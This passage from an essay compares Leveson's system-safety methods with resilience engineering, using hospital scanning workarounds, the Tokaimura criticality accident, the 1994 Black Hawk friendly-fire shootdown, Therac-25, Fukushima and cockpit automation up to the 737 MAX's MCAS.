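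This finding is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on adaptation, because the better nurses are at adapting, the less their managers learn. Resilience engineers have a good reply. They say managers should go and watch ordinary work, as Hollnagel recommends, instead of waiting for reports, since a visitor who spent an hour on the ward would probably notice the clipboard.

Managers sometimes already know about workarounds, however. Koppel and colleagues found that workarounds and their causes were "neither rare nor secret". Staff reported them frequently, committees discussed them, and suppliers knew about many. Some hospitals acted on what they learned. One group replaced the batteries in all its scanning machines, and changes to software and policies reduced several workarounds. But knowing about a problem evidently does not guarantee that anyone will fix it, so watching work on the ward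 would not guarantee a fix either.

### Rasmussen's boundary and the Tokaimura accident

Rasmussen's 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why a workplace may become less safe without anyone deciding to make it so. He pictures people working within three boundaries: one beyond which the organisation loses too much money, one beyond which the workload becomes unacceptable, and one beyond which the work is unsafe. Managers push people away from financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and people push themselves away from overwork by finding easier methods. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

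People easily notice the financial and workload boundaries because they see the accounts and feel tired, but the safety boundary may be invisible. Leveson points out that people usually find it only by crossing it, and that even then an accident does not always follow. Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection make the boundary even harder to notice, since people who bypass one layer see no effect while the others still hold. Each group may relax its own precaution without knowing that another group has done the same.

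On 30 September 1999, three workers at a nuclear-fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution of enriched uranium for an experimental reactor. Too much enriched uranium in one vessel can start a nuclear chain reaction, called criticality. The official procedure limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and called for mixing the batches in a tall, narrow column, whose shape let so many neutrons escape that a chain reaction could not sustain itself.

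The company had already departed from this procedure. Its workers dissolved the uranium in steel buckets, which was quicker than using the proper equipment, and the company had added this method to its manual without the regulators' permission. The three workers then added their own shortcut, pouring the solution from the buckets into a wide tank that was more convenient than the narrow column. During the seventh batch, with about 16 kilograms of uranium in the tank, a chain reaction began. It continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two of the workers later died from the radiation.

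The accident supports Leveson's argument for controlling known hazards through design. Engineers had understood criticality for more than fifty years, and the narrow column was an excellent control because it did not depend on anyone counting batches. But the plant also had a wide tank that workers could pour the same solution into. The regulators had assumed that a criticality accident was not credible when they approved the plant. If every vessel had been narrow, the workers' shortcut would have saved time without killing anyone.

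Somebody watching ordinary work at the plant would have seen the buckets long before the accident, as a resilience engineer could point out, but this would have helped only if the observer understood criticality. The workers had received little training in it, and the first six batches gave them no reason to stop. People can learn to adapt safely if small mistakes have small, visible consequences, but the workers at Tokaimura had no such chance. A nurse who starts the medicine round too late, by contrast, gets complaints and can start earlier the next day.

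As a remedy, Rasmussen wanted organisations to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people learn to cope with them. Identifying the boundaries requires the kind of analysis that Leveson recommends, and learning to cope with them is closer to what resilience engineers want.

### What happens when everyone follows the rules

Trade unions have long known that following procedures exactly can bring an organisation to a halt, so the lesson of Tokaimura may not be that workers should simply follow them. In a work-to-rule campaign, employees protest by following every rule exactly. American air traffic controllers did this in the summer of 1968, in a campaign their union called Operation Air Safety. They kept strictly to the official minimum distances between aircraft, and flights at busy airports suffered long delays.

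Such campaigns are good evidence for the resilience engineers' claim that work-as-done differs from work-as-imagined. If controllers had normally kept to the official distances, keeping to them would not have delayed anyone. A hospital whose nurses followed every policy would probably also run late, and the delay could harm patients.

Leveson could accept all of this but draw a different lesson from the controllers' campaign. The minimum distance between aircraft is a hazard control, and controllers evidently had to cut into it to keep to the airlines' timetables. That might mean that the distance was larger than necessary, or that the airports had scheduled too many flights. The delays show that controllers had been departing from the rule, but not whether this was safe, so somebody still has to work out how close together aircraft can fly.

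### Giving nurses a safe way round

Hospitals can allow some departures from the scanning procedure without tolerating the clipboard. Leveson says designers often let people deviate from a safety constraint when necessary, but control when they may do so. The override in Koppel's hospitals works roughly this way and, unlike scanning a spare label, gives the hospital a true record of the problem.

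Managers could easily make matters worse by treating overrides as misconduct. Patterson and her co-authors saw nurses give priority to what the computer monitored. If a hospital ordered every ward to scan 98 per cent of its patients, nurses might well use copied barcodes where they would previously have used the override. The scanning rate would rise while fewer patients had their identity checked. A high override rate is therefore in some ways a healthier sign than a perfect scanning record, provided that managers read the reasons given for overrides and act on them.

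The hospital could then buy better wristbands, keep the override and require a second identity check whenever a nurse uses it. Engineers from either school could support this plan, but they would still disagree about overrides unrelated to faulty wristbands, such as those for patients who are asleep, in isolation or too agitated to scan. A system-safety engineer would want the hospital to work out a safe procedure for each situation. Koppel and colleagues expect new workarounds whenever the technology, the work or the patients change, so a resilience engineer would spend more of the money on having enough nurses on the evening round to deal with whatever comes up.

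## How each side explains an incident

Most workarounds on a hospital ward do no harm, and nobody investigates them. Investigators usually arrive after a loss, when they already know the outcome. Engineers of both schools would tell them to look beyond the person who made the last mistake, but would disagree about where to look. The difference is easiest to see in an accident that several groups of researchers have analysed. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather over northern Iraq, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters.

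### Two helicopters in the no-fly zone

After the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters entered the zone that morning with 26 people on board, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The pilots reported to a controller on an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew track and direct other aircraft. The helicopters landed at the town of Zakhu and left half an hour later for Irbil, deep inside the zone.

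Two Air Force F-15s then arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft. At about the same time, the helicopters flew into a mountainous area, and their radar returns faded from the AWACS screens. The lead F-15 pilot picked up a slow, low-flying contact. He queried it with an electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft and got no consistent reply. When he reported the contact, the AWACS crew told him they had nothing there. He reported it again, and a controller confirmed a radar return but did not say that it might be friendly.

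Each F-15 pilot flew past the helicopters once. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two." He later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot understood this as confirmation. Each pilot fired one missile, and everyone on the helicopters died.

An Air Force board investigated the accident for 42 days, and its president attributed it to a "chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from headquarters and ended with the two pilots. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the board had not discussed the F-15 pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to an officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop the attack. It also found that the board's president had wrongly concluded that the fighters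 got no electronic reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. Of the 14 officers the military investigated, one was acquitted by a court martial, ten received a letter of reprimand or a milder measure, and three faced no action.

### Leveson's explanation

An Air Force official familiar with the investigations said that they had identified more than 130 mistakes. That many mistakes need to be organized in some way. In 2002, Leveson, Allen and Storey tried out the model now called STAMP on the accident in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. They started from the hazard of a pilot mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and shooting at it, then worked up through the control structure. At each level, they asked which constraint should have prevented this and why people had not enforced it. The table shows a small part of the result.

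| Level | Constraint | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft equipment | Aircraft must not fire on friendly aircraft | The radios were incompatible, and the identification system replied only intermittently |
| F-15 pilots | Pilots must know who is in the zone and follow the rules for opening fire | Briefings had told them that no friendly helicopters were there, and they did not wait for approval to fire |
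| AWACS crew | Controllers must prevent pilots from misidentifying aircraft | Crew members disagreed about who was responsible for tracking helicopters |
| Commanders | Army and Air Force procedures must fit together, and somebody must check what crews do | Army flight details arrived late or not at all, and nobody audited the crews' practice |

Several apparent mistakes by operators look different in light of their orders and what their superiors knew. The helicopter pilots, for example, had not switched to the radio frequency for the no-fly zone. But the operation's commander testified that staff had described staying off that frequency as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios. The F-15 pilots' orders told them to turn off the anti-jamming mode when talking to several other types of aircraft, but the list omitted Black Hawks. Switching frequency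 would therefore not have let the crews talk to each other.

Leveson and colleagues found that people at every level misunderstood the situation. The F-15 pilots had trained on photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, without the extra fuel tanks that made these helicopters resemble Hinds. The controller in contact with the helicopters thought they were near the edge of the zone. Their pilots had given him a code word for their destination, but he did not know which town it meant and did not look it up. Another officer on the AWACS noticed a helicopter symbol floating loose on the screen and sent an electronic arrow to the senior director's display to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

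The commander was mistaken too, although he had tried to see for himself. He often flew as a passenger on the helicopters and believed the AWACS was following them well. He also flew F-16s and saw that their pilots received the helicopter schedule, so he assumed every squadron did. The leader of that F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get it, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their leader had not asked for the schedule. Because one squadron had adapted sensibly, the commander did not see that the official arrangement did not work.

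### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", which he describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire. He did not belong to the resilience school, but his explanation is close to its thinking.

The drift begins because planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others to do exactly what they are supposed to. On an ordinary day the units hardly affect one another, so the rules seem wasteful and each unit settles into a method that suits its own work. These methods can last for years because nothing tests them together. When the units suddenly depend on one another, each assumes the others are following the written rules, even though it has stopped following some of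 them itself.

The AWACS crews' treatment of helicopters fits this description. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to pass them to a second controller when they entered it. Helicopters usually stayed near the edge and soon left, so the crews left them with the first controller to avoid two handovers. Officials had also let helicopters enter the zone before the fighters swept it, because the helicopters went to Zakhu so often. Both habits were reasonable for short trips. On the day of the long trip to Irbil, the controller responsible for the fighters did not know that the helicopters were in the zone, and the fighter pilots were relying on a rule that nobody entered before them.

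Practical drift does not explain everything that happened, because two of the problems are hard to describe as sensible local adaptations. Two experienced instructors were on the AWACS to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping. Officials also told GAO that F-15 pilots in the operation had been poorly disciplined and that the two pilots involved had no reason to hurry.

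Leveson and her co-authors also describe crews moving towards more efficient methods, but they add a mismatch that no operator created. In what they call asynchronous evolution, one part of a system changes without a matching change in another. For example, the Air Force bought new radios but the Army did not. When commanders reorganised the operation in 1991, they abolished the post responsible for communication between the Army and Air Force headquarters without replacing it. Studying only how controllers' habits had drifted would not reveal either problem.

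The two explanations also lead to somewhat different repairs. Leveson and her colleagues wanted compatible equipment, consistent procedures, and regular checks that local habits had stayed within safe limits. The military made some of these changes quickly, and within 24 hours commanders had started adding helicopter flight times to the daily air schedule. An Air Force team later made about 140 recommendations, and the military took hundreds of corrective actions in all.

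On Snook's theory, crews will gradually abandon many of the new rules as well, especially those that slow them down on quiet days. A resilience engineer would therefore put more effort into helping each unit learn how its neighbours really worked. No representative of the helicopter detachment had attended the Air Force's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months, and one who came regularly might have corrected several wrong assumptions. Leveson would welcome a representative at the meeting, but she would also want somebody to decide whether crews could go on skipping the handover. A resilience engineer might let them go on skipping it and ask the first controller to speak up whenever a helicopter was going further than usual.

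### How investigators proceed

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) turns Leveson's approach into a five-part procedure. Investigators first define the hazard and list the events without blaming anyone, noting the questions each event raises. They then draw the control structure that should have prevented the loss. Next they ask what each person, group or device in it was responsible for, what it did, and what information and pressures made that seem right. After that they look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or unmanaged change. Finally they recommend improvements and arrange to check whether these work.

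Leveson describes a real hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug needed before surgery. A conventional investigation might have called this omission the root cause. The same thing happened three times before investigators applied Leveson's methods. They found that the operation was new to the hospital, that the nurse had never needed to give the drug in similar cases, and that nobody had told her of the change. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not show who should give it, and everyone thought somebody else was giving it. The investigators therefore had to interview managers as well as the nurse and examine the record system, and their findings pointed to changes in procedures, communication and the management of new operations.

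Investigators in the resilience tradition have no single standard method, but they typically begin by asking each participant Dekker's question, why an action made sense at the time, about each stage of the event. On the AWACS, they would ask why the crew took the helicopter symbol off the screen. The senior director explained at his court martial that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed, and that leaving the symbol in place would have given a false picture to commanders on the ground, who were watching the same display.

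These investigators also ask people who were not involved how the same work goes on other days. Hollnagel recommends first describing how everyday work succeeds, then looking for ways its variations could lead to a loss of control. The main product is a detailed narrative that colleagues can use to understand one another's work, including what people did to keep matters from getting worse. Some investigators leave repairs for a separate meeting so that the search for a quick fix does not cut the questions short. The risk is that a hospital ends up with an excellent narrative but no new procedure, and loses a fourth patient's drug.

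Both methods depend on witnesses being able to speak freely, but the witnesses in the Black Hawk investigation could not. The task-force commander had begun a safety investigation, in which the Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality. The Secretary of Defense replaced it the same day with a more public inquiry, whose purposes included preserving evidence for disciplinary action. The F-15 pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and the explanations they gave immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later.

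### Other methods on the same accident

The shootdown has become something of a test case for methods of accident analysis. *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) used it to review how well such methods handle accidents in which several systems interact.

*Fratricide* (Rafferty, Stanton and Walker, 2009) analyses the shootdown with EAST, a combination of methods for studying tasks, communications and who knew what. Its most useful result is an account of how the F-15 pilots became convinced that no friendly aircraft were near. The pilots knew that a Black Hawk might fly that day. But the rule about entering the zone, the flight schedule, the briefing, the AWACS crew's replies, the electronic check and finally the sight of the fuel tanks all seemed to rule out friendly helicopters. By the end, only strong contrary evidence could have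 changed the pilots' minds. Leveson and her co-authors mention most of these influences but sort them by level and type, so a reader can easily miss how the belief strengthened from minute to minute. On the other hand, their upward search explains how the commander came to believe that the schedule was reaching everyone.

The numbers in the EAST analysis are less informative. Rafferty and colleagues scored the teams' coordination at 1.9 out of 3 and suggested that low coordination might have contributed to the accident. But without a score from an uneventful day, nobody can tell whether 1.9 is low. This is a good reason to study ordinary work, as resilience engineers do.

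FRAM would probably give a third explanation. An analyst would describe functions such as tracking a helicopter, handing it over and sweeping the zone, and ask how each usually varied. The unusually long flight would stand out because it made the skipped handover and the early entry matter at the same time. The analyst would be less likely to identify the abolished liaison post as a factor unless the model included the work of headquarters. A STAMP analyst has to examine headquarters, but may treat the skipped handover as a missing control without finding out how often crews skipped it.

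Ranking the methods by how many factors analysts find with them would be a mistake, because everyone who analysed the shootdown knew the outcome and drew on much the same evidence. *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn, 2004) applies Why-Because Analysis to information from the executive summary of the board's report and compares the result with Snook's. Analysts who start from the board's findings risk repeating its errors, even with a good method.

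Practitioners also have to be able to use the method. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, held interviews and focus groups with 29 safety experts. The focus groups worked through an example about protecting railway maintenance staff from trains. Participants with and without experience of FRAM identified ways variations could combine to cause harm, and they valued the detailed recommendations that the Safety-II view produced. But some did not understand the ideas behind it, or found FRAM slow and complicated. Farooqi and colleagues note that FRAM has no rule for when to stop adding detail. These opinions about usefulness don't show whether the recommendations would have made the railway safer.

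### Could either claim be false?

Hochstein summarizes Leveson's view as the claim that accidents are invariably due to design errors. Leveson uses "design" so broadly that it is hard to imagine an accident that would refute this. If the F-15s and Black Hawks had carried compatible radios, the design error would have been something else. Read this way, the claim contains no information about any particular accident. It works as an instruction about where to look, and should be judged by whether following it leads to useful repairs.

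A narrower, falsifiable claim is that people had enough information before the accident for a competent analyst to recognise the problem, and had the resources to put a control in place. The shootdown easily meets both conditions. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and had urgently asked for a way to talk to the fighters. Poor flight discipline had caused so many close calls that the operation held a safety meeting about it the week before the shootdown. The commander had asked more than once for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, and a superior had refused. Putting helicopter flights on the daily schedule would have taken few resources.

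Other accidents might fail the test. Leveson observes that procedures that worked against most viruses were less effective against Covid-19, and it would be harsh to accuse every hospital of a design error for not knowing this in advance. She also wrote in 2020 that she had investigated many accidents in which the operators' actions made sense afterwards but would have been very hard to predict. She can still attribute these accidents to design errors if the designers could have controlled the hazard without predicting the actions, but an investigator would have to show this for each accident.

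Hollnagel's claim that success and failure happen in basically the same way has a similar weakness. Leveson suggests that it may mean only that both have causes, which no accident could contradict. A testable version would be that the habits that contribute to accidents are about as common on days without accidents, which investigators can check by counting. In the Black Hawk case the evidence seems mixed. Crews routinely left helicopters with the first controller. But the AWACS crew were working together for the first time, after one simulator session instead of the required two, and the helicopters went much further than usual.

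Suppose that crews skipped the handover on 95 of every 100 helicopter flights. Skipping it could not explain why the accident happened on 14 April rather than on the previous flight, but a handover might still have prevented the accident and saved 26 lives. To notice both the skipped handover and the new crew, an investigator would have to look at normal work as well as at what was unusual that day.

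### Learning from uneventful days

Leveson writes that she cannot imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right. She says they already know why drivers normally brake in time and need to find out why a particular driver didn't. Hollnagel proposes asking "what did not go right", which she thinks is the same as asking what went wrong.

Leveson is convincing about brakes but not about the AWACS, because the commanders did not know how its crews normally handled helicopters. Snook had attributed the missed handover in the shootdown to a faulty computer terminal that made it harder for the two controllers to communicate. In their own analysis, Leveson and her co-authors could reject this explanation only because they had found out that crews normally skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side.

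Hollnagel also argues that studying ordinary work would save effort, because one description of a daily activity and its expected variation could replace hundreds of thousands of incident reports. Leveson doubts that anyone could list all the ways people vary a complicated job, or know which of them are safe. She also defends the reports. Pilots and air traffic controllers have voluntarily reported incidents to America's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and analysts have used the reports to get cockpit designs changed. A pilot who reports nearly misreading an instrument has usually landed safely, so analysts also learn from flights that ended well.

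Her main objection, which also applied to the clipboard of spare labels, is that uneventful use hides the boundary of safe operation. Her Therac-25 example shows how. This computer-controlled machine treated cancer patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Operators had used it hundreds of times before the first massive overdose. Between 1985 and 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died.

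Two of the overdoses happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The operator had typed the code for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to the code for electrons. If an operator finished this correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software did not register the change properly. The patient then got the strong beam with no target in the way. The fault appeared because this operator had become quick through practice, while new operators typed too slowly to trigger it.

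Even without such a change, a run of safe treatments proves less than it seems to. If every treatment carried a 1 in 167 chance of an overdose, 500 treatments in a row would still pass without one about 5 per cent of the time:

(166 ÷ 167)^500 ≈ 0.05

After 500 uneventful treatments, the usual 95 per cent standard of confidence would not rule out an accident risk of 1 in 170 per treatment, which would be intolerable for a radiation machine. The calculation also assumes that the next 500 treatments will be like the last 500, but they were not, because the operator was getting faster.

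This is a decisive argument against treating the absence of accidents as proof of safety. It is weaker against Hollnagel's recommendation to study how people do the work. An observer at Tyler could have seen the operators getting faster and growing used to frequent error messages that they could clear with a single key. The observer would still have needed an engineer to work out that fast typing was dangerous. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that blocked the beam and protected patients from a similar software fault, whether or not anyone had noticed how quickly operators typed.

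The commander in Iraq is an awkward example for resilience engineers because he did watch ordinary work. He rode in the helicopters and flew with a fighter squadron at a time when the operation had gone more than three years without an accident, and he came away reassured. He mistakenly generalised from the one squadron that had obtained the schedule for itself. He would have learned more from visiting the F-15 pilots' morning briefing, or from the formal audit that Leveson and her colleagues wanted.

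## Operators as the safeguard for automation

The commander in Iraq used the flights he happened to join to judge how well the AWACS followed helicopters. Airlines study ordinary flights more systematically, by sending trained observers to sit in cockpits and record what crews have to deal with. These records are the best-known evidence that operators keep automated systems safe.

### How often pilots deal with malfunctions

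The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) reviews how pilots use cockpit automation. Regulators, researchers and people from the industry wrote it to update a 1996 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It draws on observations of 9,155 normal flights around the world. Observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of flights and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Crews completed only one flight in ten as originally planned and entered in the flight computer. The working group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

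Pilots handle most malfunctions with a checklist, but some malfunctions have none. In 2003 a missile hit a DHL cargo aircraft over Baghdad and disabled its hydraulic controls. The crew steered back to the airport by varying engine thrust. The working group mentions this flight as one of the rare cases in which pilots had to rely on their own knowledge and skill.

Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA, used the 20 per cent figure to answer an argument for removing pilots. Uber had written in 2016 that the safest air taxis would be fully autonomous ones, because pilot error is a leading cause of deaths. As Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, pointed out, this presupposes that pilots make flying less safe. He tested the idea with a calculation that he called a thought experiment:

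- Between 2007 and 2016, jets around the world made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents.
- Earlier research had implicated human error in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. Taking the higher figure gives about 310.
- If pilots managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of the flights that had no accident, they did so about 48.8 million times.

Dividing the last number by the one before it gives the ratio that people now quote:

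48.8 million ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000

According to Holbrook's *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (2024), pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. The British pilots' union, BALPA, uses the figure to oppose flying with smaller crews. Its *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety* adds that the figure counts only interventions in response to malfunctions, so the real number of successful interventions is probably far higher.

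The working group defined a threat as something that can make a flight more complicated and potentially reduce its safety margins, which includes many events that would never have brought an aircraft down. The ratio therefore does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they help to cause. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) make a stronger claim in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, where they describe the same flights as having malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". The observers did not estimate how many flights would have crashed if nobody had responded, and that number greatly affects how the ratio should be interpreted.

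| Malfunctions that would have become accidents without pilots | Accidents prevented | Prevented for each accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.16 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The comparison also assumes that removing the pilots would leave the rest of the aircraft unchanged. Engineers would presumably automate the response to many malfunctions, so the fair comparison is with that redesigned aircraft, which does not exist yet.

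The working group also found that malfunctions were a factor in only about four of the 26 accidents it reviewed, or 15 per cent, whereas they occurred in a larger share of normal flights. This does not establish that pilots deal with malfunctions so well that they hardly matter, because the sample was small and the group chose these accidents because they concerned control of the flight path.

Holbrook's calculation refutes Uber's inference. The share of accidents that involve human error can't show whether people make flying more dangerous without an estimate of how many accidents they prevent. Airlines collect little information about the accidents people prevent. According to Holbrook and colleagues, pilots and controllers seldom report adapting to routine disturbances because they regard it as part of the job. The same report cites an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at American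 airports, in which only 12.4 per cent of flights fully followed the published descent routes. Many of the others may have deviated for good reasons, such as storms, but the tracking data could not show why.

### Three conditions for a rescue

Hollnagel writes that people can notice when something is going wrong and intervene before matters get serious. Leveson replies that this is true only if the design lets them, and takes three conditions from Rasmussen:

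1. People must be able to tell that the system has entered a hazardous state, or is about to.
2. They must have accurate information about its current state early enough to prevent a loss.
3. They must have some means of reversing the hazard or moving to a safe state.

An alarm might meet the first condition without the second. If it alerts a nurse that a patient is in trouble but doesn't show which of six drugs is responsible, she may not work out the answer in time. The third condition can still fail if she knows what to do but the antidote is in a locked pharmacy. Leveson applies the conditions to managers, regulators and software as well as to front-line operators.

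Leveson's example of a design that prevented operators from responding effectively is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's grid power, and the reactors shut down automatically. A tsunami arrived less than an hour later and disabled much of the emergency electrical equipment, which stood in basements. Leveson writes that this prevented the operators from shutting down the nuclear reaction, but the reaction had already stopped. The operators needed electricity to cool the fuel, which goes on producing heat long after the reaction stops.

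The lights and instruments went out in the control room for units 1 and 2. The crew could not read the water levels or tell whether unit 1's emergency cooling system was working, and managers wrongly believed for hours that it was. Staff took batteries from cars to power some of the instruments. One gauge then gave a false reading that water still covered unit 1's fuel, which had already begun to melt. Workers tried to open vents by hand in the dark, among rising radiation, and pumped in water with fire engines. Some equipment survived, including unit 3's batteries, which lasted for more than a day. But the crews never had enough information, time and power at once, and fuel melted in three reactors.

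Fukushima Daini, another plant owned by the same company, stood about 12 kilometres to the south. The tsunami flooded it too, and three of its four reactors lost the pumps that carried their heat to the sea. But the wave was lower there, one power line from the grid still worked, and the control-room instruments stayed on, so the staff could see how quickly each reactor was heating up. In roughly a day, about 200 people laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to connect the pumps to the parts of the plant that still had electricity. They also replaced flooded motors with ones brought from elsewhere. When the readings showed that unit 1 was in more urgent trouble than unit 2, the superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, changed the order of the work. All four reactors were stable and cold by 15 March.

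Leveson's conditions explain much of the difference between the two plants. The crews at Daiichi also improvised, so it would be unfair to blame their failure on a lack of resilience. Unlike them, Daini's crews had a working power line and instruments they could trust. The comparison is limited because the smaller wave at Daini also did less damage and left the crews more time.

Yet Daini is an equally good example for resilience engineers. Its design had failed as well, and the staff had no procedure for laying nine kilometres of cable. If they had waited for one, the surviving power line would have been useless. The two schools could agree that batteries and instruments on high ground would help a crew improvise after a flood, a fire or something nobody has thought of.

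### What automation leaves for people to do

At both plants the crews knew at once that they were in an emergency. Operators of automated systems often have a different problem, which is that the automation works so well that they rarely have to do anything.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as many of the operators' tasks as possible. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are likely to include the hardest ones. They also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

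Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Designers can add an alarm to catch what the operator misses, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If designers introduced a computer because it makes better decisions than a person could, the operator also can't easily check those decisions.

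Taking over is harder still, because hand skills fade without use and people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. An operator who has been controlling a process also has a picture of what it has been doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. Someone who takes over from a computer without warning may have only seconds to form that picture. Emergencies therefore demand more skill than normal running, but operators of automated plants no longer get the practice that would maintain it.

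Lisanne Bainbridge thought that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. The last irony in her 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training. That could be a problem for a company that automated partly to save on skilled staff.

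Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, but the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group described similar problems in aircraft thirty years later. Investigators had identified a manual handling error as a factor in more than 60 per cent of the accidents the group reviewed. In more than half, the pilots were out of the control loop, meaning they were not ready to take control when they needed to. In about a quarter, they were overconfident in the automation. Many trainers also worried that hand-flying skills were declining.

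These findings fit Bainbridge's argument but do not prove it. The group had chosen accidents in which problems with automation were likely to appear, and few of the people it interviewed could offer direct evidence of skill loss, because airlines usually do not measure it. The group did cite a 1995 study that found significant differences in manual control between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, particularly in abnormal situations. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, warns that automating the way pilots receive information may also weaken their skills, engagement and understanding.

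The working group credits aircraft automation with significant improvements in safety. But designers may count on the pilot as a backup while the automation they design makes the pilot less able to serve as one.

### When the automation does something unexpected

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with cockpit automation. They used the term "automation surprise" for cases in which the automation did something the crew did not expect, or did not do something they were counting on. Many of these surprises involved modes, which are settings that change how a system behaves. Some systems change mode by themselves, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Sarter and Woods found that even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the automation, often without realising it, because the gaps mattered only in unusual situations.

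The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 is probably an example. The crew needed to descend towards the airport at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the crew entered "33" while the autopilot was in a mode that treated it as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as steep as they intended. The aircraft flew into a mountain, killing 87 people. Airbus later changed the display so that angles and descent rates looked different.

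In STAMP's terms, the pilots at Strasbourg had a wrong model of what the autopilot was doing, and the display gave them poor feedback. Woods wanted much the same remedy as a system-safety engineer would. He and Sarter argued that automation should act like a good team member by making it obvious what it is doing and what it will do next. They did not think more training could make up for automation that hid this from pilots.

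The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents it reviewed. Some airlines had tried to prevent mode confusion by requiring pilots to call out every mode change and others to check it. This helped, but the group found that crews who followed the procedure correctly could still become confused. The pilots who avoided confusion anticipated what a mode would do before they selected it, which took more knowledge and discussion than the procedures required.

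This is good evidence for the resilience engineers, because expertise that nobody had written into the rules protected these flights. Pilots often have to acquire that expertise after training. In a Boeing survey that the group cites, 61 per cent of pilots reported repeated difficulty with flight-computer tasks during their first six months on a new type of aircraft, and only 25 per cent said their training had prepared them adequately. Anyone designing a safeguard that relies on the pilot would need to know whether it still works during those six months.

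### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots as a safeguard in the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose pitched up steeply, the engine casings produced extra lift, and the control column felt lighter than the regulations allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

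The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. A false high reading from that sensor would make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilot could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column that moved the stabiliser electrically, a process called trimming. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Boeing had first limited each MCAS movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. When flight tests led Boeing to extend MCAS to lower speeds, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

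Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would switch off its electric motor and turn it with a hand wheel, a procedure that 737 pilots already had to know. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major" in normal flight. Regulators accept a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. The assumption about pilots thus helped to justify a system that depended on a single sensor.

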